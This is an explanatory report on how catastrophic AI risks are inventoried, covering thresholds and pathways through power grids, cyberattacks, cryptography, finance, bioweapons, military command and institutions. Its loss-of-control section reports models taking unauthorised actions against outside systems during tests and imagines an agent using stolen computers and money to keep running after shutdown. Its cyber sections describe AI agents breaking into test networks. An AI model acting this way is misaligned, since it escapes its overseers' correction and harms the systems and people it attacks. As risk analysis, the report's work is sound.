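# Mapping the domains in which advanced AI could cause catastrophe, and how such inventories are built

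## What is a domain of catastrophic impact, and why list them?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task and could cause harm on a very large scale in several parts of society. People who want to prevent that usually start by writing a list. Researchers use lists to decide what to study, governments use them to decide what to prepare for, and legislators have recently begun putting them into bills. The lists differ partly because their writers disagree about AI, but also because they often list different kinds of thing and mean very different things by "catastrophic".

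### Basic terms

A *domain* is an area of civilisation where people would feel the harm from an AI catastrophe, such as the power supply, public administration or the supply of information. An *inventory* is a list of domains or risks meant to guide research, an inquiry or a law. If its entries are grouped into defined categories and subcategories, it is also a *taxonomy*.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes hazard from risk, using definitions from risk management. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *risk* includes the hazard, the events that might follow, their consequences and how likely they are. A *risk pathway* is the chain of steps from the hazard to the harm. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with biological skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury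 and death. Chin treats the model's skills only as a hazard, at the start of the chain, because the same skills serve medical research. They lead to a catastrophe only if a malicious person gets to use them and the later steps succeed.

The older literature on global catastrophes has a near equivalent of the domain. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) calls it a "critical system", meaning any system or process whose disturbance, past some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Some of these systems are natural, like the water and carbon cycles, and others are social and technical, like food, health care and utilities. The paper also notes that a critical system can fail in one place, as when a region loses its crops, without anything close to a global catastrophe. A local failure becomes a global catastrophe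 only if it spreads and the people who might have stopped it fail to do so.

### One blackout, filed four ways

Suppose attackers use an AI model to break into the control systems of several power companies, and a region loses its electricity for two weeks. There are at least four reasonable ways to classify this event, because lists sort by at least four different things.

**By source of harm**, a blackout that someone uses AI to cause is misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into malicious use, competitive races between developers or states, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses three causes: misuse, misalignment (the AI pursues goals its makers did not intend) and systemic effects that no single actor meant to produce. Sorting by source helps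 identify whose behaviour has to change. But the same blackout would go under a different heading if an AI agent had caused it by mistake, even though the harm to the region would be the same.

**By AI capability**, the attack is cyber-offence. AI companies sort this way in their own safety policies because a developer can test what a model can do before anyone has used it to hurt people. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the main companies track three categories: cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research itself. The list has no category for electricity. A model that can break into a power company can presumably also break into a bank or a hospital, and all three attacks would be listed under cyber risk.

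**By economic sector**, it belongs under utilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this kind of sorting when they asked how vulnerable each of 14 industries is to each AI risk. Sorting by sector helps a government identify which firms to inspect. It is less useful for tracking the damage, because most of the people a blackout hurts are the utilities' customers.

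**By function**, the failure is in the electricity supply, and then in whatever depends on it. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario like this. Hackers black out 15 US states and Washington DC, leaving 93 million people without power. Water pumps stop, ports close, transport stops and death rates rise as health and safety systems fail. According to Fortune (2015), the attackers disable 50 of almost 700 generators in the north-east, the power stays off for about four days, and the loss comes to $243 billion. Disabling twice as many generators for the same four days, still far short of two weeks, raises the loss to $1 trillion.

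Texas went through something similar in February 2021 with no hackers involved. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021) describes blackouts across most of the state from 15 to 18 February. In a university survey, 69 percent of Texans said they had lost power at some point that week, and about 49 percent had disruptions to their water. Estimates of the state's losses ran from $80 billion to $130 billion. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported a final official death toll of 246. Ice and cold caused some of those deaths and losses, so the figures only roughly indicate the harm a blackout would do on its own. A domain, in the sense used here, is a function like supplying heat and water, which people in Texas needed whatever had stopped the generators.

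The heading a danger is listed under can change how serious it looks. Britain's government publishes a National Risk Register, an inventory of the worst emergencies it plans for. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage "catastrophic" and warns of a "domino effect" on water, communications and transport. Cyberattacks on infrastructure have their own entries, which were rated far lower in an earlier edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the rating for an attack on the water system as "moderate", with up to 200 deaths. The two ratings are compatible because they describe different scenarios, but a reader who looked only under "cyber" would conclude that hackers can do only moderate harm, when a cyberattack is one possible cause of the catastrophic outage.

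Many lists mix all four bases. The 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues put to their experts include "competitive dynamics" (a source), "dangerous capabilities" (a capability) and "power centralization" (an effect on society). Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of their headings. A mixed list can still work well as a checklist, but nobody can add up its entries or treat high ranks for "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" as two separate findings, because the experts may have had the same disaster in mind.

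### How bad is catastrophic?

There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The lowest figures come from legislation. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York adopted the same figures in 2026, and a federal bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic uses them too, according to Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026). One AI company's safety policy defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, a threshold that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises as vague. The highest threshold is in Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic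 Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which defines a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation.

Other definitions fall in between, some counting people but not money and some counting neither. RAND (2024), the research institute that carried out a study of global catastrophic risk ordered by the US Congress in 2022, uses the idea of harm that sets back human civilisation at a global scale. The table compares these definitions and applies each to the blackout, with the Texas and Lloyd's figures as a guide to its size.

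| Who draws the line | People | Money | Other tests | Does the two-week regional blackout count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of California | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | One incident; listed kinds of AI conduct only | Yes on size, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the AI acted without meaningful human oversight |
| A company policy, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Thousands killed or injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Probably, on money |
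| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Probably, on money |
| Chin | Several million deaths | None | Or severe disruption of the global order | No |
| Grey and Segerie | About 10 percent of humanity affected | None | Wide geographic spread | No; they class regional outages as "local" |
| RAND | None | None | Civilisation set back at a global scale | No |
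| Turchin and Denkenberger | Extinction | None | Or the end of civilisation | No |

These thresholds differ in how they weigh money against deaths, as well as in how high they are set. Dividing the monetary threshold in California's law by its casualty threshold gives $20 million for each person killed or badly hurt. The same calculation for the expert survey gives $100,000 per death. Relative to a deadly disaster, an economic one therefore qualifies far more easily under the survey than under California's law. The Texas storm's losses came close to or passed the survey's $100 billion threshold, with about one four-thousandth of the deaths needed to meet the survey's death threshold. Saeri and colleagues concede that their own thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that the collapse of democracy into permanent authoritarian rule, one of their intangible harms, might be closer to 100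 million deaths than to one million.

The definition of catastrophe determines which domains a list includes. Turchin and Denkenberger use extinction as the threshold, so they exclude technological unemployment and self-driving car accidents at the outset, though AI-driven unemployment reappears in their summary table. Under that threshold, finance or public administration could matter only as steps toward a general collapse. If the only test is a million deaths, weapons and pandemics stay on the list, but the loss of trustworthy information drops out because nobody can say how many people it kills. It returns if the definition also includes intangible harm. With a threshold of 50 casualties, harm at a single chemical plant or hospital network could be enough.

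Whether a definition counts harm per incident or per year matters as much as where it sets the threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, but they note that the threshold in California's law applies to property damage from a single incident, not to a yearly total. In 2024, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 859,532 complaints, or about $19,000 each. The total is more than sixteen times California's $1 billion threshold, but no number of frauds would meet that threshold if each incident fell below it. A per-incident definition therefore leaves out every domain in which AI does its damage a little at a time.

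Experts' probability estimates also depend on the threshold. Saeri and colleagues' panel put many risks above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. An earlier forecasting exercise, which set its threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. Some of the gap must reflect who answered and when, but neither result means much unless its threshold is quoted with it.

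*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) finds no clear and rigorous justification for the figures then in use. The legislative record suggests that they came from bargaining more than measurement. A draft of the Californian bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final text sets it at 50. New York's law went from 100 to more than 50 when legislators amended it to resemble California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California treats 50 casualties as a catastrophe, while the UK government classed 200 deaths as "moderate".

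Instead of counting deaths, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, calls an event catastrophic if it demands the highest level of state response and is at first more than the state can manage. This fits the ordinary sense of the word quite well, but the same blackout could be a catastrophe in a poor country and only an emergency in a rich one, which makes the definition awkward as the basis for a worldwide list.

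### What the lists are for

The best case for making inventories comes from outside AI. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars have different causes, but as Avin and colleagues observe, any of them could darken the sky and starve people. When a table lists all three under "food", a way of producing food without sunlight looks like a much better investment than it would to someone who studied only asteroids. A government can also use the table to see which disciplines it needs to consult. The empty cells are useful too, because each is a combination of failing system and spreading mechanism that perhaps nobody has examined.

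Turchin and Denkenberger want complete lists for a related reason. They say some AI risks are "orphaned", meaning that someone described them once, but people stopped discussing them because they were unfashionable or because rival groups of researchers had quarrelled. An inventory keeps these risks under consideration until someone can estimate how likely they are.

A list defines what a government inquiry has to examine. The 2022 US law behind RAND's study required the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. People drafting laws need a list more urgently. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that in September 2026 negotiators were discussing whether to require AI companies to design their products to prevent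 "catastrophic risks". Companies can't obey such a requirement, and courts can't enforce it, until somebody has written down which risks it covers.

### From extinction scenarios to statutes

The first lists of AI catastrophes came from a few researchers thinking about machines far more capable than any that existed. Turchin and Denkenberger trace these lists back to 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, drew up a half-joking table of ways a supposedly friendly AI could go wrong. In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified dangerous AI by whether the danger arises before or after release and whether its cause is inside or outside the system. In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum proposed using fault trees, which are engineering diagrams of how separate failures combine to cause an accident. These lists were organized by what the AI does or how it comes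 to do it, and they included society mostly as what gets destroyed.

Researchers studying global catastrophe were meanwhile making lists in which AI was one danger among many. In 2018, Avin and colleagues tried out their classification on eight scenarios, which included weaponised AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and geoengineering gone wrong.

Many more lists appeared after 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote theirs for a wide audience in 2023. By the time of the 2026 expert survey, a team led by Peter Slattery had gathered 74 frameworks containing 1,725 risks and sorted most of the risks into 24 groups. Governments were also writing lists, and Chin's comparison shows that these have little in common. The American guidance he reviews describes what makes an AI system trustworthy or sorts risks by technical design and public perception. A Chinese framework separates risks inside AI systems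 from risks in their use. It divides the risks in use into cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics, which is fairly close to a list of domains. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks: cyber-offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

When legislators began using the lists, they lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from the end of civilisation to 50 casualties. Most researchers have kept higher thresholds. In September 2025, the same month California enacted its law, Chin set the threshold at several million deaths, and Grey and Segerie set it at a tenth of humanity.

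## How could advanced AI cause catastrophe through infrastructure, weapons and finance?

In most of these domains, a catastrophe would start when a person or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) gains unauthorized access to a computer or acquires skills that very few people used to have. Several other things would then have to go wrong before the harm reached even the lowest threshold that lawmakers use. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns the first step, because researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model can break into a network, but nobody can test how a country would manage without electricity for a month. The evidence on the later steps comes mainly from accidents and attacks that had little to do with AI, and it is more reassuring on the whole.

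### Electricity, water and communications

Power and water companies run their equipment with small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers, which open valves, start pumps and switch circuits. An attacker who wants to cause a blackout usually starts in the company's office network. The attacker then has to cross into the separate network that runs the equipment, work out what the controllers there do, and make them do something harmful. The need to understand the plant has long protected utilities, because every plant is different and few people know both hacking and power engineering.

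AI weakens that protection. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, changed their approach when blocked, and got from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The models did the part of the job that used to require rare expertise, though Booz Allen sells security services and the tests were not run in a working power station.

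Results from a few weeks earlier were more mixed. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude could help hackers plan attacks on the controllers that water utilities use. But *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) shows that such work could still be awkward. Researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on one controller to work on another from the same maker. The job took hours and cost hundreds of dollars. It also left the device unusable, which would defeat the purpose of spying but might be enough for sabotage meant only to stop a pump.

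Keeping the power off is much harder than cutting it. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the power companies restored it within hours by sending staff to operate equipment by hand. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a blackout that hackers did not cause, and grid operators had restored nearly all of it by the next day. To cause a blackout lasting weeks, attackers would probably have to wreck equipment that takes months to replace, in many places, before anyone disconnected it, and operators would have to be unable to run the rest by hand. Hospitals and pumping stations have backup generators, so the danger to life depends heavily on whether the power returns before their fuel runs out.

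Water supplies are more local. One utility usually serves one city, so if its pumps stop, a neighbouring city's keep working. An attack on water becomes a national disaster only if many utilities use the same controllers and the attacker can reach all of them, or if tankers and bottled water cannot make up the shortage. Communications networks are more centralised. A few systems serve a whole country, so one fault can stop everything at once. But service tends to return quickly, because engineers can usually undo a bad software change faster than they can replace a transformer.

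Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), counted 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. He attributed three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to such states. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thinks attackers will likely be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. The agency is blunter in the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), which predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

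The best reason to doubt that AI will lead to catastrophic cyberattacks is that capable attackers have had little motive to cause a catastrophe. Governments able to cut off a rival's power have mostly chosen to spy on it instead, presumably because they fear retaliation, and criminals want their victims to stay solvent enough to pay. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. If that is right, the new danger would come from people who already wanted to cause a catastrophe but lacked the skill, rather than from states that have the skill but don't want to use it that way.

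### The software underneath

An attack on one utility harms one region, but a flaw in widely used software could let attackers into thousands of organisations in the same week. Once someone finds a flaw and the software's maker publishes a fix, attackers try to exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. AI speeds up finding and exploiting flaws more easily than installing fixes, because people have to check that a fix won't break anything.

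The best recent evidence of what AI can do in cyberattacks is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Zero Energy is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, modelled on a research company rather than a power station. In April 2026, a model had become the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has much stronger defences, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both made by OpenAI, still took it over in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

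*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, attempts on a hundred such networks would cost less than $17,000. Attacking real networks would be different, though, and AISI gives many of the reasons itself. It had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, nobody was on duty to notice the intruder, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulated network was also small and unusually tidy.

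Official warnings about real attacks became more urgent during November. Releasing the NCSC's annual report on 3 November, Horne spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. At that point, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the surge in discovered ones, as Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers were using no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The two statements are consistent if attackers have so far used AI mainly to try old weaknesses faster and more cheaply. If so, the added risk for now falls mainly on organisations with poorly maintained systems.

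The American warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on 5 December. In it, "super intelligence" means AI, a usage the Trump administration ordered. The FBI says attackers have run largely automated campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Many use Artex, a program its makers intended for security testing, to automate break-ins. The same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks on public bodies and infrastructure organisations, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The attacks the FBI describes range from scouting a network to stealing data, which is serious but far less severe than cutting off a city's water.

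A run of outages in mid-November, between the two British warnings, gave people an idea of what an attack on shared systems might feel like. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones.

| November 2026 | Organisation | What stopped | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other workplace services worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix |
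| 13th | Federal Aviation Administration | US flight departures, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16th | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments, which arrived late | A software bug |
| 17th | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17th | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. At around the same time, hackers breached an unclassified CIA system, and the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. These intrusions were separate from the outages, but they made the denials harder for the public to believe.

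AI may still have contributed indirectly to at least one outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's network failed because some systems did not restart after staff patched them. The patches closed security holes that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. A faster race between attackers and defenders can therefore do damage even when defenders fix the holes first. The week is also evidence of resilience, since email, aviation, banking and a spy agency all had failures within seven days and recovered in hours or days.

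### Cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages on the internet secret and proves where they came from, so that a computer can tell a real software update from a forged one. Both functions rely on mathematical problems that are believed to be too hard to solve in a reasonable time. If an AI model found a quick way to solve one of them, whoever had the method could read private traffic, pose as a bank or a government, and send malicious updates that computers would accept as genuine.

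Part of this is no longer hypothetical. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, working separately on unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that now secure internet traffic. The weaknesses have been in the mathematics from the start and are not programming errors. The companies told the US government and agreed with it on what to disclose. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods, based on different mathematics, that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The NSA had urged a faster move to those standards on 2 December.

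Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. That seems a fair reading, but outsiders cannot check it because the companies have not published their methods. A "weakness" could be anything from a practical break to an improvement that still leaves an attack far too slow to be practical. The companies have moved their deadline for adopting the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they consider the weakness more than a curiosity.

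For the weaknesses to lead to a catastrophe, the attack would have to require few enough resources to be used widely, and someone hostile would have to have it before most important systems had migrated. The second condition is the worrying one, because two laboratories made discoveries of this kind within months of each other and, as they point out, American companies are not the only ones doing such research. Migration will also be uneven, since a technology company can update its servers in months while utilities keep some equipment for decades. Any secret traffic that a spy agency has already recorded stays exposed whatever its owners install later, but that mostly threatens secrets, and forged updates are a much likelier route to mass harm.

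### Finance

One pathway to financial catastrophe starts with a cyberattack. Attackers exploit a flaw in software or a cloud service that many banks share, stopping payments at several banks at once. Customers and lenders can't tell which banks are sound, so they pull their money out of all of them. The banks sell assets quickly to raise cash, which pushes prices down, and even banks that weren't attacked begin to look insolvent.

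The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in May 2026 that extreme losses from cyber incidents could strain banks' funding and raise doubts about their solvency, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, stresses in its account of the IMF's argument that banks depend on only a few software platforms, cloud providers and AI models. The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers in August that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system, Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*.

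The other pathway is a sell-off or bank run that happens without an attacker or a malfunction. If many banks and investors let AI agents move money, and the agents read the same news and reason alike, they may all sell or withdraw at the same moment. People would do the same in a panic, but more slowly, which gives regulators time to step in. Something similar happened on a smaller scale on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped erase nearly $1 trillion from the value of American shares within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss almost as fast.

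How close this is depends on how much authority the agents have. In an October survey of British financial firms, reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set limits, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent gave agents broad autonomy. The Bank of England's financial policy committee considers the use of agents still limited in the functions that matter most to the financial system, but it is studying the problem with simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

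AI also poses a risk as an investment. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England describes the financing behind the AI boom as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and says this makes stress in one market more likely to spread to others. Bailey (2026) also warns of a disorderly fall in markets in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. A crash in AI shares could easily cost more than $100 billion. An inventory of where AI's effects might be felt could include such a crash, but an inventory of what AI can do would leave it out because no AI system would have done anything harmful.

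These official warnings overlap more than they seem to, since Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England. There are also good reasons to doubt them. Financial damage is unusually easy to reverse, because exchanges can halt trading, central banks can lend, and banks can restore their records from backups. A catastrophe would require the records and backups to fail together, or the public to lose trust in the authorities. The Bank of England found the British system resilient through a year of war in the Middle East, rising borrowing costs and sharp swings in AI shares. The IMF gave two more reasons, according to Security World Market. The strongest AI hacking tools were not yet widely available, and banks' specialised software is harder to attack than open-source code. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly, and the first had begun to by November, when the NCSC blamed part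 of the rise in attacks on cheap and capable open models.

The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which authorities must handle several cyber incidents at once. These tests should give some of the first direct evidence on the later steps of the cyberattack pathway.

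### Biological and other weapons

Biology is the domain in which a small group could most plausibly kill millions of people, because a contagious disease spreads on its own. Someone has to intend an attack, learn how to carry it out, obtain materials, make the pathogen and release it. The disease then has to pass easily from person to person, and public health services have to fail to contain it. AI could help most with learning, by explaining and troubleshooting work that used to require years of training.

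The main dispute is over how much AI helps. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues gave expert virologists difficult questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, and OpenAI's model o3 scored higher than 94 percent of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested actual laboratory work rather than answers to questions. In its trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5 percent of the people with AI completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 percent of the others, which is no real difference, though the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is the strongest evidence for the sceptics, but its models are now well over a year old, and a similar trial with today's models might have a different result.

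Official assessments are cautious about dismissing the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by experts for more than 30 countries, says that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making such weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models do help, so it is a reasonable basis for precautions but not for estimating how likely an attack is.

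History partly supports the sceptics. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempted attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed. It turned to nerve gas, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. Better advice might have fixed some of the cult's technical mistakes, which is what worries people about AI, but it would still have needed materials, patience and secrecy.

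Chemical weapons do not reproduce, so the harm they cause is roughly proportional to the quantity released. A group would need an enormous amount to reach one researcher's threshold of a million deaths, but far less to reach a threshold of 50 casualties. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which AI advice cannot supply. AI is more likely to contribute to a nuclear catastrophe through states that already have the weapons.

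### Military command

Armed forces want AI because it can sort through sensor data and suggest targets faster than people can. Suppose two rivals both rely on it in a crisis. One side's system mistakes an exercise or a fault for the start of an attack and recommends a response. The officers have minutes to decide and little ability to check the recommendation, so they approve it. The other side's system then detects real preparations for war and recommends a stronger response. This would end in nuclear war only if the people with authority to stop the escalation failed on both sides and the direct lines between the governments failed too.

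In the classic near miss, which involved no AI, a Soviet satellite system reported in September 1983 that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with more missiles. An officer who had seen an AI system be right many times might find it harder to doubt its next warning.

Direct evidence about AI comes from war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against each other in simulated nuclear crises. At least one model used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The result is a good argument against letting such models decide anything about nuclear weapons, but weak evidence about what will happen, because the models knew only a written scenario and no government proposes to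 put them in charge. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

That agreement covers the final decision but not the warnings, maps and options that reach the person who makes it. All of these are harder to get right when time is short. The FBI already advises organisations under automated attack to let software cut off affected systems first and have staff review the decision afterwards, which is sensible for an office network but would be alarming for a missile force. Ordinary failures are also a risk. When the NSA lost a classified network in November, officials could say within the day that maintenance was the cause, but during a confrontation with another nuclear power they might have had to make decisions before they knew that.

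### Loss of control

Nearly all these pathways begin with a person who wants to do harm. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals that the people responsible for them did not choose, and those people cannot stop them. It could lead to catastrophe in every domain because it doesn't require a malicious human to start it. Chin's account of biological risk, in which a model's skills become dangerous only when a malicious person can use them, no longer holds if the model itself initiates the harm.

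An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, as AISI's test suggests, and an agent with access to accounts can move money. To make a weapon, it would have to pay people to do the physical work or deceive them into doing it. To act through military command, it would need authority that someone gave it or that it gained by hacking. Cyberattacks are therefore the most likely route, and perhaps a step toward the others, since an agent could use stolen computers and money to keep running after its operators tried to shut it down.

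Small incidents of this general kind have already happened. Martin reports that during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, advanced models took unauthorised actions against outside organisations' systems. The Bank of England cites recent incidents as evidence of how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both singly and in groups. These incidents show that models exceed their instructions in practice, but not that a model could survive a determined effort to switch it off. A catastrophe would require a model that could, or one that did its damage before anyone noticed. Sceptics can also point out that the models were taking part in hacking tests and had been assigned to break into systems. Others can reply that agents will also work outside tests, and that their instructions will often be open to misreading.

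If a domain is an area where people would feel harm, loss of control does not belong on the list, because it seems to be a source of harm. Californian law takes roughly this view, making loss of control a condition that a cyberattack must meet to count as catastrophic. The EU's code of practice, however, lists it as a risk in its own right.

There are two good reasons for a separate entry. First, a power company can protect itself against intruders, but it can do nothing about the aims of a model that somebody else trained, so if the list contained only sectors, nobody would be responsible for that work. Second, people are still in charge after a blackout, a bank run or even a pandemic, and can repair the damage. If AI systems had taken over the means of repair and were working against the people trying to use them, a disaster in any domain could become permanent. In the extreme case, humanity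 would lose the power to decide its own future, which many researchers would call a catastrophe even if nobody died.

That last possibility is a harm in itself and deserves its own place on a list of domains. In less extreme cases, it is clearer to treat loss of control as a cause and list it under the domain it would damage, such as electricity or finance.

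## How could advanced AI cause catastrophe through institutions, information and work?

Courts, elections and labour markets can fail less visibly than a power station, which either produces electricity or doesn't. Judges may keep hearing cases and people may keep voting long after their decisions have stopped having any real effect. A catastrophe in one of these domains would have no death toll to mark it, and perhaps no clear date. Anyone who lists such a domain therefore has to describe an *end state*, a condition so bad and so hard to reverse that people would call it a catastrophe even if nobody had died.

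### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Most writing about AI catastrophes has been about sudden ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) calls these *decisive*, meaning that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, kills everyone or does damage from which humanity never recovers. She contrasts them with *accumulative* catastrophes, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

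She sets her example in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked material has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust institutions riot. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

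The blackout does most of its damage through domains that had been weakening for years. A society with sound banks and a trusted government might have got through it, as Spain and Portugal got through their blackout in 2025.

The least convincing part is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the world could never recover from a crisis of this kind.

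### Government and courts

An agency usually starts by having AI draft decisions that officials check. The drafts are mostly right and the caseload grows, so officials approve them faster. The agency then stops training people to do the job without the system. After some years, nobody there can tell a bad decision from a good one, and neither can the courts, which have bought similar tools to clear their own backlogs. Eventually, citizens can't successfully challenge anything the government does to them, because the people with the authority to overturn a decision no longer understand it.

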